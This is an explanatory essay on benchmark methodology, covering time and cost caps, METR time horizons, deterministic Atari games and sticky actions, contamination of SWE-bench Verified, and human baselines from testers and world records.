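One remedy is to limit the time without reward instead of the total playing time. An episode ends after five minutes (18,000 frames) without reward, and otherwise can last up to 100 hours. This rule stops the Tennis agent that won't serve and the frozen BattleZone game, but lets a good Atlantis agent keep playing. It wouldn't stop an agent in a reward loop like the one in Bank Heist, because the agent keeps receiving reward.

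Seven years later, not everyone has adopted the rule. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) describe an agent that learns reusable skills on its own, and they stop every episode after 30 minutes. (Machado also led the work that used a five-minute cap.) They test it on ten games that other researchers had selected from those on which progress had been slow. The cap probably does little harm in several of them. Pong ends at 21 points, Freeway has a built-in time limit, and none of the agents they compare scored above zero in Pitfall!. They also compare their agent with published results for older ones, and a different cap would have made that comparison harder.

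### Budgets for language-model agents

A harness may set an attempt's budget in steps, money, elapsed time or tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).

Limits on steps, tokens and cost favour different agents. A limit on steps favours an agent that packs several commands into one step, while a limit on tokens disadvantages a model that reasons at length before it acts. Under a limit on cost, a model can do more work when its developer cuts the price, even though the model hasn't changed.

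Whether an agent finishes within a limit on clock time depends partly on the machines it runs on. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no exact running times for agents, because these times vary greatly with the company hosting the model and the set-up. An agent that needs 11 hours for a task on a fast server might need 13 on a busy one, and would then fail under a 12-hour limit.

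When a limit ends an Atari game, the agent keeps the points it has scored, so these limits mostly lowered the scores of the strongest agents, which would have gone on scoring. A repair agent that runs out of budget halfway through a patch gets nothing. Limits in agent benchmarks therefore cause slow agents to fail, including some that are slow because they are careful. For example, an agent that runs all the tests before it submits a patch uses more of its budget than one that submits its first draft.

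*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 70 text games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by experiment. A run counted as a loss if it reached its spending or time limit, and these limits differed between models. Most runs had a limit of $200 per game, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had $100, and the open models, which ran on a hosted server, had a limit of 12 hours instead.

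No reasonable change to the caps would close the gap between Claude Opus 5, which won 50 of the 70 games, and the weakest model, Qwen 3.6 27B, which won one. When comparing two models with similar totals, it would help to know how many of each model's losses were runs that hit the cap.

Battleday and colleagues reran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro under the same conditions, but gave it the rules of each game. It won 69 games, up from 18, so the $200 was enough to play nearly every game to the end. It may still have been too little for discovering the rules, because experimenting takes extra moves and each move costs money.

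METR has a more direct safeguard. It runs an agent six times on each task, with a limit on tokens and time. Its staff then check whether the model had enough tokens. This check helps distinguish an agent that couldn't do a task from one that ran out of tokens.

Some tests of language models add up points, so a cap affects their scores as it did on Atari. *TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) turned the screens of 23 Atari games into written descriptions so that language models could play them. The benchmark was built for games of up to 100,000 steps, but the paper's own experiments stopped at 1,000, "for cost saving". At about five descriptions a second, that is a little over three minutes of play, which is shorter than either of the old Atari caps.

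The evaluation probably stopped there because of the computing time required. The whole evaluation took about 820,000 minutes on A100 chips, or more than a year and a half on a single chip. If computing time grows in proportion to the number of steps, games of 100,000 steps would take over 150 years on a single chip.

### A single cap or a curve

Cost is the best argument for a cap, because an agent without one could spend any amount on a task it will never finish. Even with a cap of $200 per game, a single attempt at each of the 70 games in *DiG-bench* can cost up to $14,000 per model.

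The Atari remedy doesn't help here. Five minutes without a point is a fair sign that an Atari game has stalled, but a pass-or-fail task normally gives no reward until it is graded, so a no-reward rule would stop good and bad agents alike. A harness could look for other signs of a stall, such as an agent repeating the same failed command, but somebody would have to decide which signs count.

A cap can also reflect what users want. If a programmer needs a fix before lunch, an agent that takes days to find it is no use, so a run that hits the cap is a failure for that programmer. Another programmer may be happy to leave an agent running all weekend, so a single cap can't suit them both. Atari caps weren't justified by users' needs, since no user needed a game of Atlantis to end within half an hour.

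The alternative is to report the success rate as a curve:

success rate at budget b = tasks passed using no more than b / tasks in the benchmark

Suppose one agent passes 40% of its tasks for less than $1 each and never passes another, however much it spends, while a second passes 20% for less than $1 each and 60% for less than $20. With a cap of $1 per task, the first agent scores twice as high as the second, but with a cap of $20 it scores 40% to the second's 60%. The curve of pass rate against spending shows both results, and a reader with a particular budget can still read a single score from it.

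Testers can draw the curve without many extra runs. They can run each agent once with a generous budget, record how much it had used when it submitted each answer, and count the passes that would have fit within smaller budgets. Toromanoff and colleagues did much the same when they recorded scores at five and 30 minutes. This method is less reliable if agents can see how much of their budget remains, as the models in *DiG-bench* could see their remaining steps for each level, because an agent may work differently when it knows it has little left. Tight budgets would then need separate runs.

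On Atari, agents' rankings change with at least one kind of budget, the amount of play they learn from. In *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, Korkmaz (2026) trained well-known agents with 200 million frames and with 100,000 interactions. With the smaller budget, the dueling network design of 2015 did much better than three later, more elaborate agents, C51, QRDQN and IQN. Researchers working with small budgets had left the older design out of their comparisons because they assumed that the best agent after 200 million frames would also be the best after 100,000 interactions.

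Korkmaz also gives a mathematical argument for why this can happen. A simpler learner has less to learn, so it can perform better when data are scarce, even though it makes larger errors when data are plentiful.

Lintunen and Machado found a smaller reversal. They ranked agents by average score over the last 10% of training. When they instead used the area under the whole learning curve, which rewards fast learning, IQN and Rainbow changed places.

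These results concern how long an agent learns, so they don't show that the ranking of language-model agents also changes with how long they may work on a task. *DiG-bench* and *TextAtari* can't show whether it does either, because they tested each model under only one cap. But the Atari results are a good reason to check, and anyone who already has the logs can do so with little work. The last point on the curve is still a capped result, so it would help if testers also reported the share of runs that were still going at that point.

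### When the tasks are too short

A benchmark without long tasks can't show how an agent handles them, however large the budget. Li and colleagues surveyed 163 benchmarks for sequential decisions and found that the median task took about 10 steps. Tasks on the web or in desktop software typically took fewer than 50, and only four benchmarks reached 100,000 steps.

Benchmarks for language-model agents can produce ties like those in Atlantis, though the ceiling on scores comes from the length of the tasks rather than a time cap. If all the good agents pass nearly every task, they all score near 100%, and the few points between them may come from chance or faulty graders.

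METR measures how long a task an agent can handle, rather than what share of tasks it passes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the task length, in human working time, at which an agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The agent itself doesn't necessarily work for two hours, and METR finds agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

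To find the horizon, METR first needs a human time for every task. It pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve for each agent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time, α reflects how capable the agent is, and β is how fast its chances fall each time the task doubles in length. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

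This works well if the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. Suppose the longest tasks take people 8 hours and an agent passes 90% of them. Its horizon is longer than 8 hours, and METR can only estimate it by extending the curve past the longest tasks. The curve crosses 50% at about 37 hours if β is 1 and at about 101 hours if β is 0.6. The suite has no tasks that long, so METR can't check which is right. Under this formula, an agent that passed every task would have no finite horizon.

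METR had roughly this problem in 2026. According to its February progress report (METR, 2026), the tasks behind the original estimates had mostly taken people 8 hours or less. When METR released a larger suite in January, it acknowledged that the suite still had relatively few tasks that were hard for the newest models (METR, 2026).

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, advised against taking the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The suite had few very long tasks, and for many of those METR had guessed the human time instead of measuring it.

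Small choices in the analysis also began to matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, its horizon estimates fell by up to 20% for recent models and by less for older ones. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), uses much longer tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the newest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. He puts the doubling time of models' time horizons at roughly 3.6 months. At that pace, a suite whose longest tasks are four times the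 best model's horizon would be too short in about seven months.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the estimates to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

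Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on METR's scale are equally hard, though they don't dispute the exponential growth. They reanalysed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for an AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They recommend checking how closely human time tracks difficulty whenever longer tasks are added to a suite.

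METR warns against reading too much into the 50% horizon. A model can reliably pass some tasks of about that length and reliably fail others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from capable people who were new to the project, and someone who already knew it would usually be faster. Most of the tasks behind the earlier estimates are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic grading, and agents do worse on messier work.

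The November update includes tests of some of that messier work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

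## Deterministic games, fixed tasks and memorised solutions

The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and for its first few years the ALE had none either. Every game began in exactly the same state, and the same actions always led to the same outcome. If an agent playing Space Invaders fired at frame 300 and hit an alien, it could repeat the same 300 frames of joystick movements in the next game and hit the same alien again. An environment like this is deterministic, which Machado and colleagues write as:

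p(s′ | s, a) = 1

where s is the current state of the console, a is the agent's action, and s′ is the only state that can follow.

In a deterministic game, an agent can get a high score without looking at the screen by memorising a sequence of actions that worked and repeating it. This is called open-loop behaviour. Researchers hoped they were measuring closed-loop behaviour, in which the agent responds to what it observes.

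### The Brute

To show how far memorisation could go, Machado and colleagues tested an algorithm called the Brute, which does little else. The Brute stores every game it has played in a branching tree. Each point in the tree is a history, meaning the full list of actions taken and images received since the game began. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Start a game and follow the most valuable path in the tree, but occasionally try a random action. These random actions become rarer in parts of the tree that the Brute has visited often, which are mostly near the start.
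2. When the game ends, add its history to the tree.
3. Work backwards from the end of that game and update the value of each action along the way.
4. Start again from the beginning.

The update in step 3 is:

value of action a after history h = r + γ × (value of the best known action after h′)

where r is the reward that the action earned, h′ is the history once the action has been added to it, and γ is the discount on later rewards.

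Suppose the Brute's best game so far earned 300 points, 200 of them in the first 411 steps. In a later game it repeats those 411 steps, fires at random on step 412 instead of moving left, and finishes with 340. Ignoring the discount, firing at that point is now worth 140 points and moving left is worth 100, so the Brute will fire there in future. One trial is enough because an action that worked once in a deterministic game will always work after the same history. If the game were unpredictable, the Brute would have to try each action many times to estimate its average value.

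After 50 million frames, or about ten days of play, the Brute averaged 6,909 points on Asterix, against 3,501 for DQN. It also scored about twice as much as DQN on Space Invaders, but DQN was far ahead on the other three games in the test. The Brute did better in an earlier evaluation with different rules, where it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

### Sticky actions

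Machado and colleagues wanted to make memorisation fail without making the games harder for agents that didn't rely on it. Their solution was sticky actions. When the agent chooses action a at step t, the ALE executes:

- a, with probability 1 − ς
- the action it executed at step t − 1, with probability ς

"Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment" recommends setting the stickiness, ς, to 0.25. A new action then usually takes effect at once, and a delay of three or more steps happens only about 1.6% of the time (0.25³). A player who watches the screen can easily cope with this. But a single delay ruins the Brute's run, because it puts the game in a state that the stored sequence doesn't fit. If a sequence changes action 50 times, the chance that every change takes effect on time is 0.75⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million.

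| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost most of its score on every game, while DQN's scores hardly changed. Even DQN's drop on Asterix was smaller than the normal spread between its training runs.

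Researchers had already tried milder remedies, most commonly starting each episode with a random number of steps, often up to 30, in which the agent did nothing. But after that the game was as deterministic as before, and with only 31 possible starts, a program like the Brute could memorise a sequence for each. In Freeway, waiting at the start makes no difference. Other researchers started episodes from positions that a human player had reached, but the game was still deterministic from there. This method also made scores hard to compare, because an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong can't reach 21 points.

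Random actions throughout the game would defeat the Brute, but they would also hurt good players. In Q*bert, a single wrong hop can send the player off the pyramid. A sticky action only continues what the agent was already doing, and the agent can cancel it by choosing something else.

Machado and colleagues reproduce an older experiment that compared two versions of the same learning method, one that memorised and one that had trained with random disturbances. The memorising version did better than the other when the games were deterministic but significantly worse when they were mildly random, so a researcher who tested only on deterministic games would have picked the more fragile agent.

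### Agents that fail on easier games

Sticky actions vary a game's timing but don't change the game itself, so an agent can pass this test and still depend on details that happen to hold in the one version it trained on.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of trained agent on altered versions of their games. People cope with such changes, but the agents did far worse, even when the altered game was simpler than the original. The paper concludes that the agents rely on shortcuts.

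In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's position is a good guide to the ball's. An agent could learn to watch the paddle instead of the ball, and it would then miss easy shots whenever the opponent behaved differently. Such an agent wouldn't be open-loop, because it would still respond to the screen.

The altered games belong to a set called HackAtari. *HackAtari* (2024) had reported a similar result for agents trained with PPO, which did worse on every variation tested, while people did better on all but Boxing. Agents trained on the modified games learned to play them well, so the games weren't too hard for the learning methods. What the agents had learned from the original games didn't carry over. However, nothing in their training had rewarded them for coping with a changed game, and the human players had a lifetime of experience of how balls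 and opponents behave.

### What stays the same in an agent benchmark

For language-model agents, "deterministic" can describe the environment or the agent, and people often confuse both with a fixed task list.

SWE-bench is close to deterministic, because its container holds the same files at the start of every attempt and most commands give the same output each time. GAIA and τ-bench are less so. In GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, agents use the live web, and in τ-bench they serve a simulated customer whose replies can vary.

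SWE-bench Verified has consisted of the same 500 public tasks since August 2024. They come from 12 open-source Python projects, and anyone can read the developers' fixes.

A language model normally picks each word with some randomness, so two attempts at the same task soon diverge. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero doesn't make an agent fully repeatable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set it to zero for the models that allow it and still saw results vary between runs. They attribute the variation to causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and server load.

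A language model would therefore be bad at Brute's method, because it would seldom repeat hundreds of commands exactly. But if it has seen a bug's fix in training, it doesn't need to repeat them, because it can explore the code in any order and still write that fix.

Researchers call training data contaminated when it includes test tasks or their answers. A model trained on such data resembles the Brute in that its score depends on stored information about one test and is poor evidence of how it would do on another. But the Brute stores a sequence of actions, which one unexpected delay makes useless, while the model stores an answer that is still useful after delays, failed commands and wrong turns. So the randomness that cut the Brute's score on Asterix to 308 points would barely lower the score of a model that has memorised the answer.

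The Brute and a contaminated model also get their information differently. The Brute finds its sequence through millions of frames of trial and error in the game, with the same access that DQN had, while the model has read a programmer's solution. The Brute has no skill to fall back on, but the model may remember only a file name or half of a fix and have to work out the rest. The model's score mixes memory with ability, so researchers have to estimate how much each contributes.

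### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI worked with software engineers to create SWE-bench Verified by removing faulty tasks from the original SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. It cited two problems, each of which makes the other worse.

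One problem was that many tests were wrong. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. That is 16% of the whole benchmark. In one task, the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so an agent that fixes the problem correctly but gives the function another name will fail.

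The other was contamination. For each task, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test what three other models had memorised, over up to 15 turns. All three (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced the fix for one task, including the line numbers, from little more than the task's ID.

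Memorising a fix helps more when the tests are faulty, because they may require an arbitrary name that a programmer couldn't guess without having seen the fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it had memorised roughly which version of the software introduced that parameter.

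Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points. The best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. There is no evidence that the gain came from those tasks, but an effect of this size could easily change which of two leading models ranks first.

OpenAI shows that persistent questioning can get a model to recall a fix, but not that the model uses the memory in an ordinary attempt. GPT-5 also had the answer while asking the questions and could have revealed part of it, although another model checked the strongest cases for such leaks. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model remembered.

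A comparison with code outside the benchmark is more informative. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) summarises work by Liang and colleagues, who found that models could name the right file path up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% of the time elsewhere. The 53% means that a model can often work out a file's name from the description of a bug, so only the difference, at most 23 points or so, is a sign of special familiarity with the benchmark.

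Contamination also varies between models and benchmarks. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), agents build whole programs from a specification, and the researchers checked how much of the resulting code was copied from the public original. They split the agent's code into overlapping runs of 12 tokens and calculated:

containment = runs that also occur in the original / all runs in the agent's code

Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on between 24 and 30 of the 186 tasks, while eight other models did not exceed it on any. By contrast, *SWE Atlas* (2026) looked for copying in its own tasks, which involve reorganising existing code, and found that agents such as Opus 4.7 wrote new solutions. Checks like these catch only close copying, so a model that remembers how a fix works and writes different code for it would pass.

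### Renaming the code and keeping the bug

A better way to find out how much a model depends on familiar material is to change the material and leave the problem alone. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, did this to SWE-bench Verified. They changed each task in four ways:

- they reworded the description of the bug
- they renamed the project's files, functions and other parts
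- they reordered the code within files
- they rewrote the code near the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same

In Django, a popular toolkit for building websites, the name `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The agent sees only the new names, and software translates its commands back so that everything still runs. The bug is still there, and the original tests still decide whether the agent has fixed it. Each task came in three differently altered versions, and the researchers averaged the results:

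| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Average actions, original | Average actions, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46 | 100 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51 | 92 |

The four models' success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The largest fall, Gemini's, overstates the typical effect because Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination. None of the four is among the strongest models now available, and a stronger model's success rate might fall by more or less.

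Chen and colleagues tested each change separately on three models. Rewording the description had almost no effect, while renaming lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points and accounted for most of the drop. The agents also had to search much harder. On one Django task, an agent needed 37 actions with the familiar names and 217 with the new ones, and it submitted the same fix both times. The harness limited each attempt to 250 actions, so some of the extra failures may have occurred because agents ran out of actions before they found the bug.

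The drop might not measure memorisation, because names carry meaning, and a programmer would also find it harder to repair a database tool in which queries have been renamed ledgers. To test this objection, Chen and colleagues altered 110 tasks that GPT-5.4-mini could not have seen in training because they were newer than the model. Its success rate stayed at 17.27%, and its number of actions rose by only 8%, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified.

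This supports their explanation, but the success rate is weaker evidence than it appears, because GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 of the 110 new tasks. If renaming had lowered its success rate by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer, and chance could hide a difference that small. The number of actions is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a few solved tasks.

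The experiment also can't separate memory of a particular fix from general knowledge of Django. Only memory of the fix is contamination in the sense that worried OpenAI. Knowing where things are in Django is a useful skill that experienced Django programmers have too. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues gave each model only a task's identification number and parts of its description, and looked for details that the model could only have remembered. Every model recalled actual code or test details on more than 18% of the tasks, so some of the familiarity goes beyond general knowledge of the project.

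### Injected errors

Several groups have built harnesses that sometimes don't do what the agent asked, which is the closest equivalent in form to sticky actions. *OccuBench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated professional work, ran nine leading models with and without faults in their tools. Some faults were explicit, such as a timeout message, and others were silent, such as a reply with some of the data missing.

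Silent faults lowered the average completion rate from 67.5% to 53.4%, and Claude Opus 4.6's rate from 71.5% to 53.9%. Explicit errors lowered completion rates less, presumably because an error message prompts the agent to try again.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on GAIA and τ-bench with a 20% chance of a fault, and most of the models coped well. The faults were failed connections, logins and tool calls, which are usually easy to notice, so this doesn't contradict *OccuBench*. Rewording the instructions produced larger differences between models, though it had barely affected Chen and colleagues' agents. A likely reason is that an agent repairing code can learn what it needs from the code, while an agent serving a customer has to rely mostly on the wording.

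The same random tool failures can reduce a weak model's success rate much more than a strong model's. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), Claude still succeeded on 40–45% of tasks when 40% of tool calls failed, while a Llama model fell from 20% to 8%.

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness as the share of its success rate that an agent keeps:

robustness = min(success rate with the change / success rate without it, 1)

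The same calculation works for game scores:

| Agent and change | Share kept |
|---|---|
| The Brute on Asterix, sticky actions | 4% |
| DQN on Asterix, sticky actions | 89% |
| GPT-5.4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, altered code | 76% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash on SWE-bench Verified, altered code | 92% |
| Nine models on *OccuBench*, silent faults | 79% |

These changes aren't equally severe, so small differences in the table mean nothing. But the language models are clearly much closer to DQN than to the Brute. If most of their passes came from blind repetition, they would have lost far more.

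Machado and colleagues required that sticky actions not make the games harder for agents that don't exploit determinism, and DQN's scores confirm that they didn't. Injected errors also fail this requirement, because missing data makes a task harder for anyone, including a careful person. A drop under silent faults is therefore a useful measure of how well an agent copes with bad tools, but it is not evidence that the agent had memorised anything. And a model that remembers a fix could pass despite the faults. Renamed code is a better test for memory, even though it looks less like sticky actions.

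### Tuning on the test games

Researchers can also overfit a learning method to a benchmark, even if no agent memorises anything. Every method has settings that researchers must choose, and if they do this by trying many values on the test games, the settings will partly fit the quirks of those games.

Bellemare and colleagues guarded against overfitting by tuning and testing on separate games, but few later researchers did the same. Machado and colleagues found that some tuned their settings on the entire suite and others chose different settings for each game, which defeats the purpose of testing a general method. They urged researchers to return to using separate games for tuning and testing.

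*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) reports that this practice has become less common and that papers usually present results on a single set of games. Castro argues that this matters because nobody needs a better Atari player; researchers want methods that work on new problems, and a field that rewards small gains on one benchmark will favour methods that suit it.

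One of his examples concerns Rainbow, whose settings suited 200 million frames of training. SimPLe, a method designed to learn from little play, reportedly beat Rainbow when both had only 100,000 steps. Other researchers then adjusted Rainbow's settings for the shorter test and found that it did significantly better, so the original comparison had mostly measured which method had suitable settings.

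Castro recommends that researchers keep using the ALE, but tune on one set of games, compare methods only on another, and use the games to find out why a method works. Many Atari games came with switches for different modes and difficulty levels, and the version of the ALE that introduced sticky actions lets researchers use them. An agent could therefore train on one mode of Freeway and be tested on another. Delfosse and colleagues likewise call for tests on variations that agents haven't trained on.

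Developers of language-model agents face the same temptation. A company that compares two versions of its harness on SWE-bench Verified and keeps the better one is tuning on the test, even if its model was never trained on the answers.

### Private and newly written tasks

Some evaluators go further than Atari researchers did by keeping their test tasks secret or writing new ones. OpenAI recommends tasks that experts write privately, as in its own GDPval benchmark, where trained reviewers also grade the work. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) uses newly written programming tasks instead of old GitHub issues, and describes a similar benchmark, DeepSWE, whose 113 original tasks have never appeared in any project's public code. Models cannot have memorised solutions to such tasks, at least until the solutions circulate.

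Moving to another set of public tasks is cheaper but less reliable. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. By July it had withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and noted that the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

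*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and stops agents from looking up answers during the test. Agents can still remember answers from training, because the solutions were public before developers trained the models. The strongest systems now solve almost all the tasks in this version, but their scores alone can't show how much memory helped.

Developers can also exclude tasks from their results if a model may have memorised the solutions. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic screened three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation when it released Claude Opus 4.7, and left the flagged tasks out of its headline scores. This is a sensible precaution, but outsiders have to trust the developer's screening, and scores are no longer comparable if developers remove different tasks.

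Rabanser and colleagues prefer benchmarks that generate tasks, so that testers can change names, formats and faults for every test. This is the closest equivalent to sticky actions in Atari, which made each game slightly different but kept the rules the same for every agent.

Nobody knows in advance how hard newly written tasks are, a problem that generated variations of old tasks avoid. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but only 17.27% of the 110 newer tasks. The newer tasks may be harder, so contamination may not explain the whole 30-point gap. Altering the code of the old tasks lowered the same model's score by 11.2 points, which is a much better estimate of how much familiarity helped.

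## Human baselines: testers, record holders and experts

An Atari agent with a human-normalised score of 100% has matched the average score of one reference player, a professional games tester. DeepMind's Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues hired the tester for their 2015 paper on DQN, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. The tester practised each game for about two hours and then played about 20 episodes of at most five minutes each, and the average score across those episodes became the human score for that game. The tester used the same emulator as the agent, at the console's normal speed and with the sound off, and couldn't pause, save or reload a game.

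The comparison was careful in some ways, since the human tester and DQN both played without sound and in games that ended after five minutes. But the tester had only two hours of practice, while DQN trained on about 38 days of non-stop play per game, roughly 460 times as much.

Mnih and colleagues counted a game as human level if DQN reached 75% of the tester's score, which it did on 29 of 49 games. Later papers mostly raised the threshold to 100%, and some called an agent that passed it "superhuman", though this only meant beating one tester's average score. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, objects to using the word for DeepMind's Agent57, which beat the human score on all 57 games in the usual suite.

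The usual human scores may not come from the sessions described in 2015. Toromanoff and colleagues credit the lower of the two human scores for Ms. Pac-Man (6,951.6, against 15,693) to the 2015 paper as well, but the two scores can't both be the same average. So the two hours of practice and the five-minute limit may not apply to the scores that researchers divide by, as Lu and colleagues still did in July 2026.

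### World records

Serious players can submit their best scores to Twin Galaxies, a website that keeps video-game records. In July 2019 Toromanoff and colleagues collected its records for 58 of their 61 games and put them on the usual scale, as if each record holder were an agent. The median record was about 4,400% and the mean was about 99,300%. Rainbow's published median was about 200% and its mean was about 800%.

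The mean is so high largely because of Video Pinball. The reference human scored 17,667.9 there, only slightly more than the 15,721 that an agent gets by pressing buttons at random, and the record is over 89 million. Dividing the record's margin over random play by the human's margin gives about 4.6 million per cent, which accounts for roughly four-fifths of the mean over 58 games. The median is a better guide, and it implies that on half of the games the reference human covered at most about 2.3 per cent of the distance from random play to the record.

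Toromanoff and colleagues therefore put the record in the human's place in the formula. The Ms. Pac-Man record is 290,090 points, so the agent that scored 87% on the usual scale now gets:

(6,090.74 − 307.3) / (290,090 − 307.3) = 5,783.44 / 289,782.7 ≈ 0.02

That is 2%. The ten-copy version, which was well above human level at 144%, gets 3.3%.

Rainbow's published scores fall to a median of 4.2%, and it beats the record on two games. (The lower median of 2.61% in the discussion of time caps came from retraining Rainbow under stricter rules.) The new scale doesn't simply shrink every score by the same factor, though, because the reference human was much closer to the record on some games than on others. Rainbow-IQN, playing without a time limit, shows this:

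| Game | Reference human, record = 100% | Rainbow-IQN, reference human = 100% | Rainbow-IQN, record = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up 'n Down | 13% | 995% | 134% |
| Boxing | 13% | 777% | 99% |
| Breakout | 3% | 600% | 20% |
| Seaquest | 4% | 111% | 5% |
| Private Eye | 68% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

On the usual scale, the agent looks about equally superhuman on Boxing and Breakout. But it has almost reached the best possible result on Boxing and is a fifth of the way there on Breakout. Reaching 100% on the usual scale is also much harder on Private Eye than on Breakout.

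### Are the records a fair comparison?

The human records come from a few specialists, and each is the best game anyone has submitted. Toromanoff and colleagues follow rules that score an agent by its average over 100 consecutive episodes. A good player's average would fall well short of that player's best game, so comparing an agent's average with a human record makes the agent look worse than an equally skilled player.

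The agents also played with sticky actions, which repeated their previous move a quarter of the time, while the record holders played without them. Sticky actions lowered DQN's scores only slightly, but those scores were far below the records, and a delayed move may do more harm to a player close to a record.

Agents have an advantage over human record holders because they don't need to sleep. Rainbow-IQN beat the record on four games, and on three of them (Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids) it was still playing and gaining points after 100 hours. On such a game, an agent that never dies will eventually pass any record, even if its play is only competent.

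A game may also cap a record below what the player could have scored. The records for Seaquest, Beam Rider and Chopper Command are all 999,999, apparently because the score counter has only six digits.

Fan accepts human records as the right standard for final scores but wants "superhuman" to cover speed of learning too. Agent57 trained on 100 billion frames, which is 52.7 years of continuous play. Fan points out that nobody has practised an Atari game for that long, since the games weren't that old. Fan proposes that researchers compete on how well an agent plays after 200 million frames.

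But people bring years of knowledge to a game they have never played. Toromanoff and colleagues give the example of River Raid, in which the player flies a plane that needs fuel. Shooting a fuel container earns points at once, while collecting it lets the player fly for longer. The agents died quickly because they lacked a person's knowledge of what fuel is for. Counting only frames of play leaves out the years in which the human player learned about fuel, ladders and skulls, so it exaggerates how much faster people learn.

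### Choosing the human to suit the question

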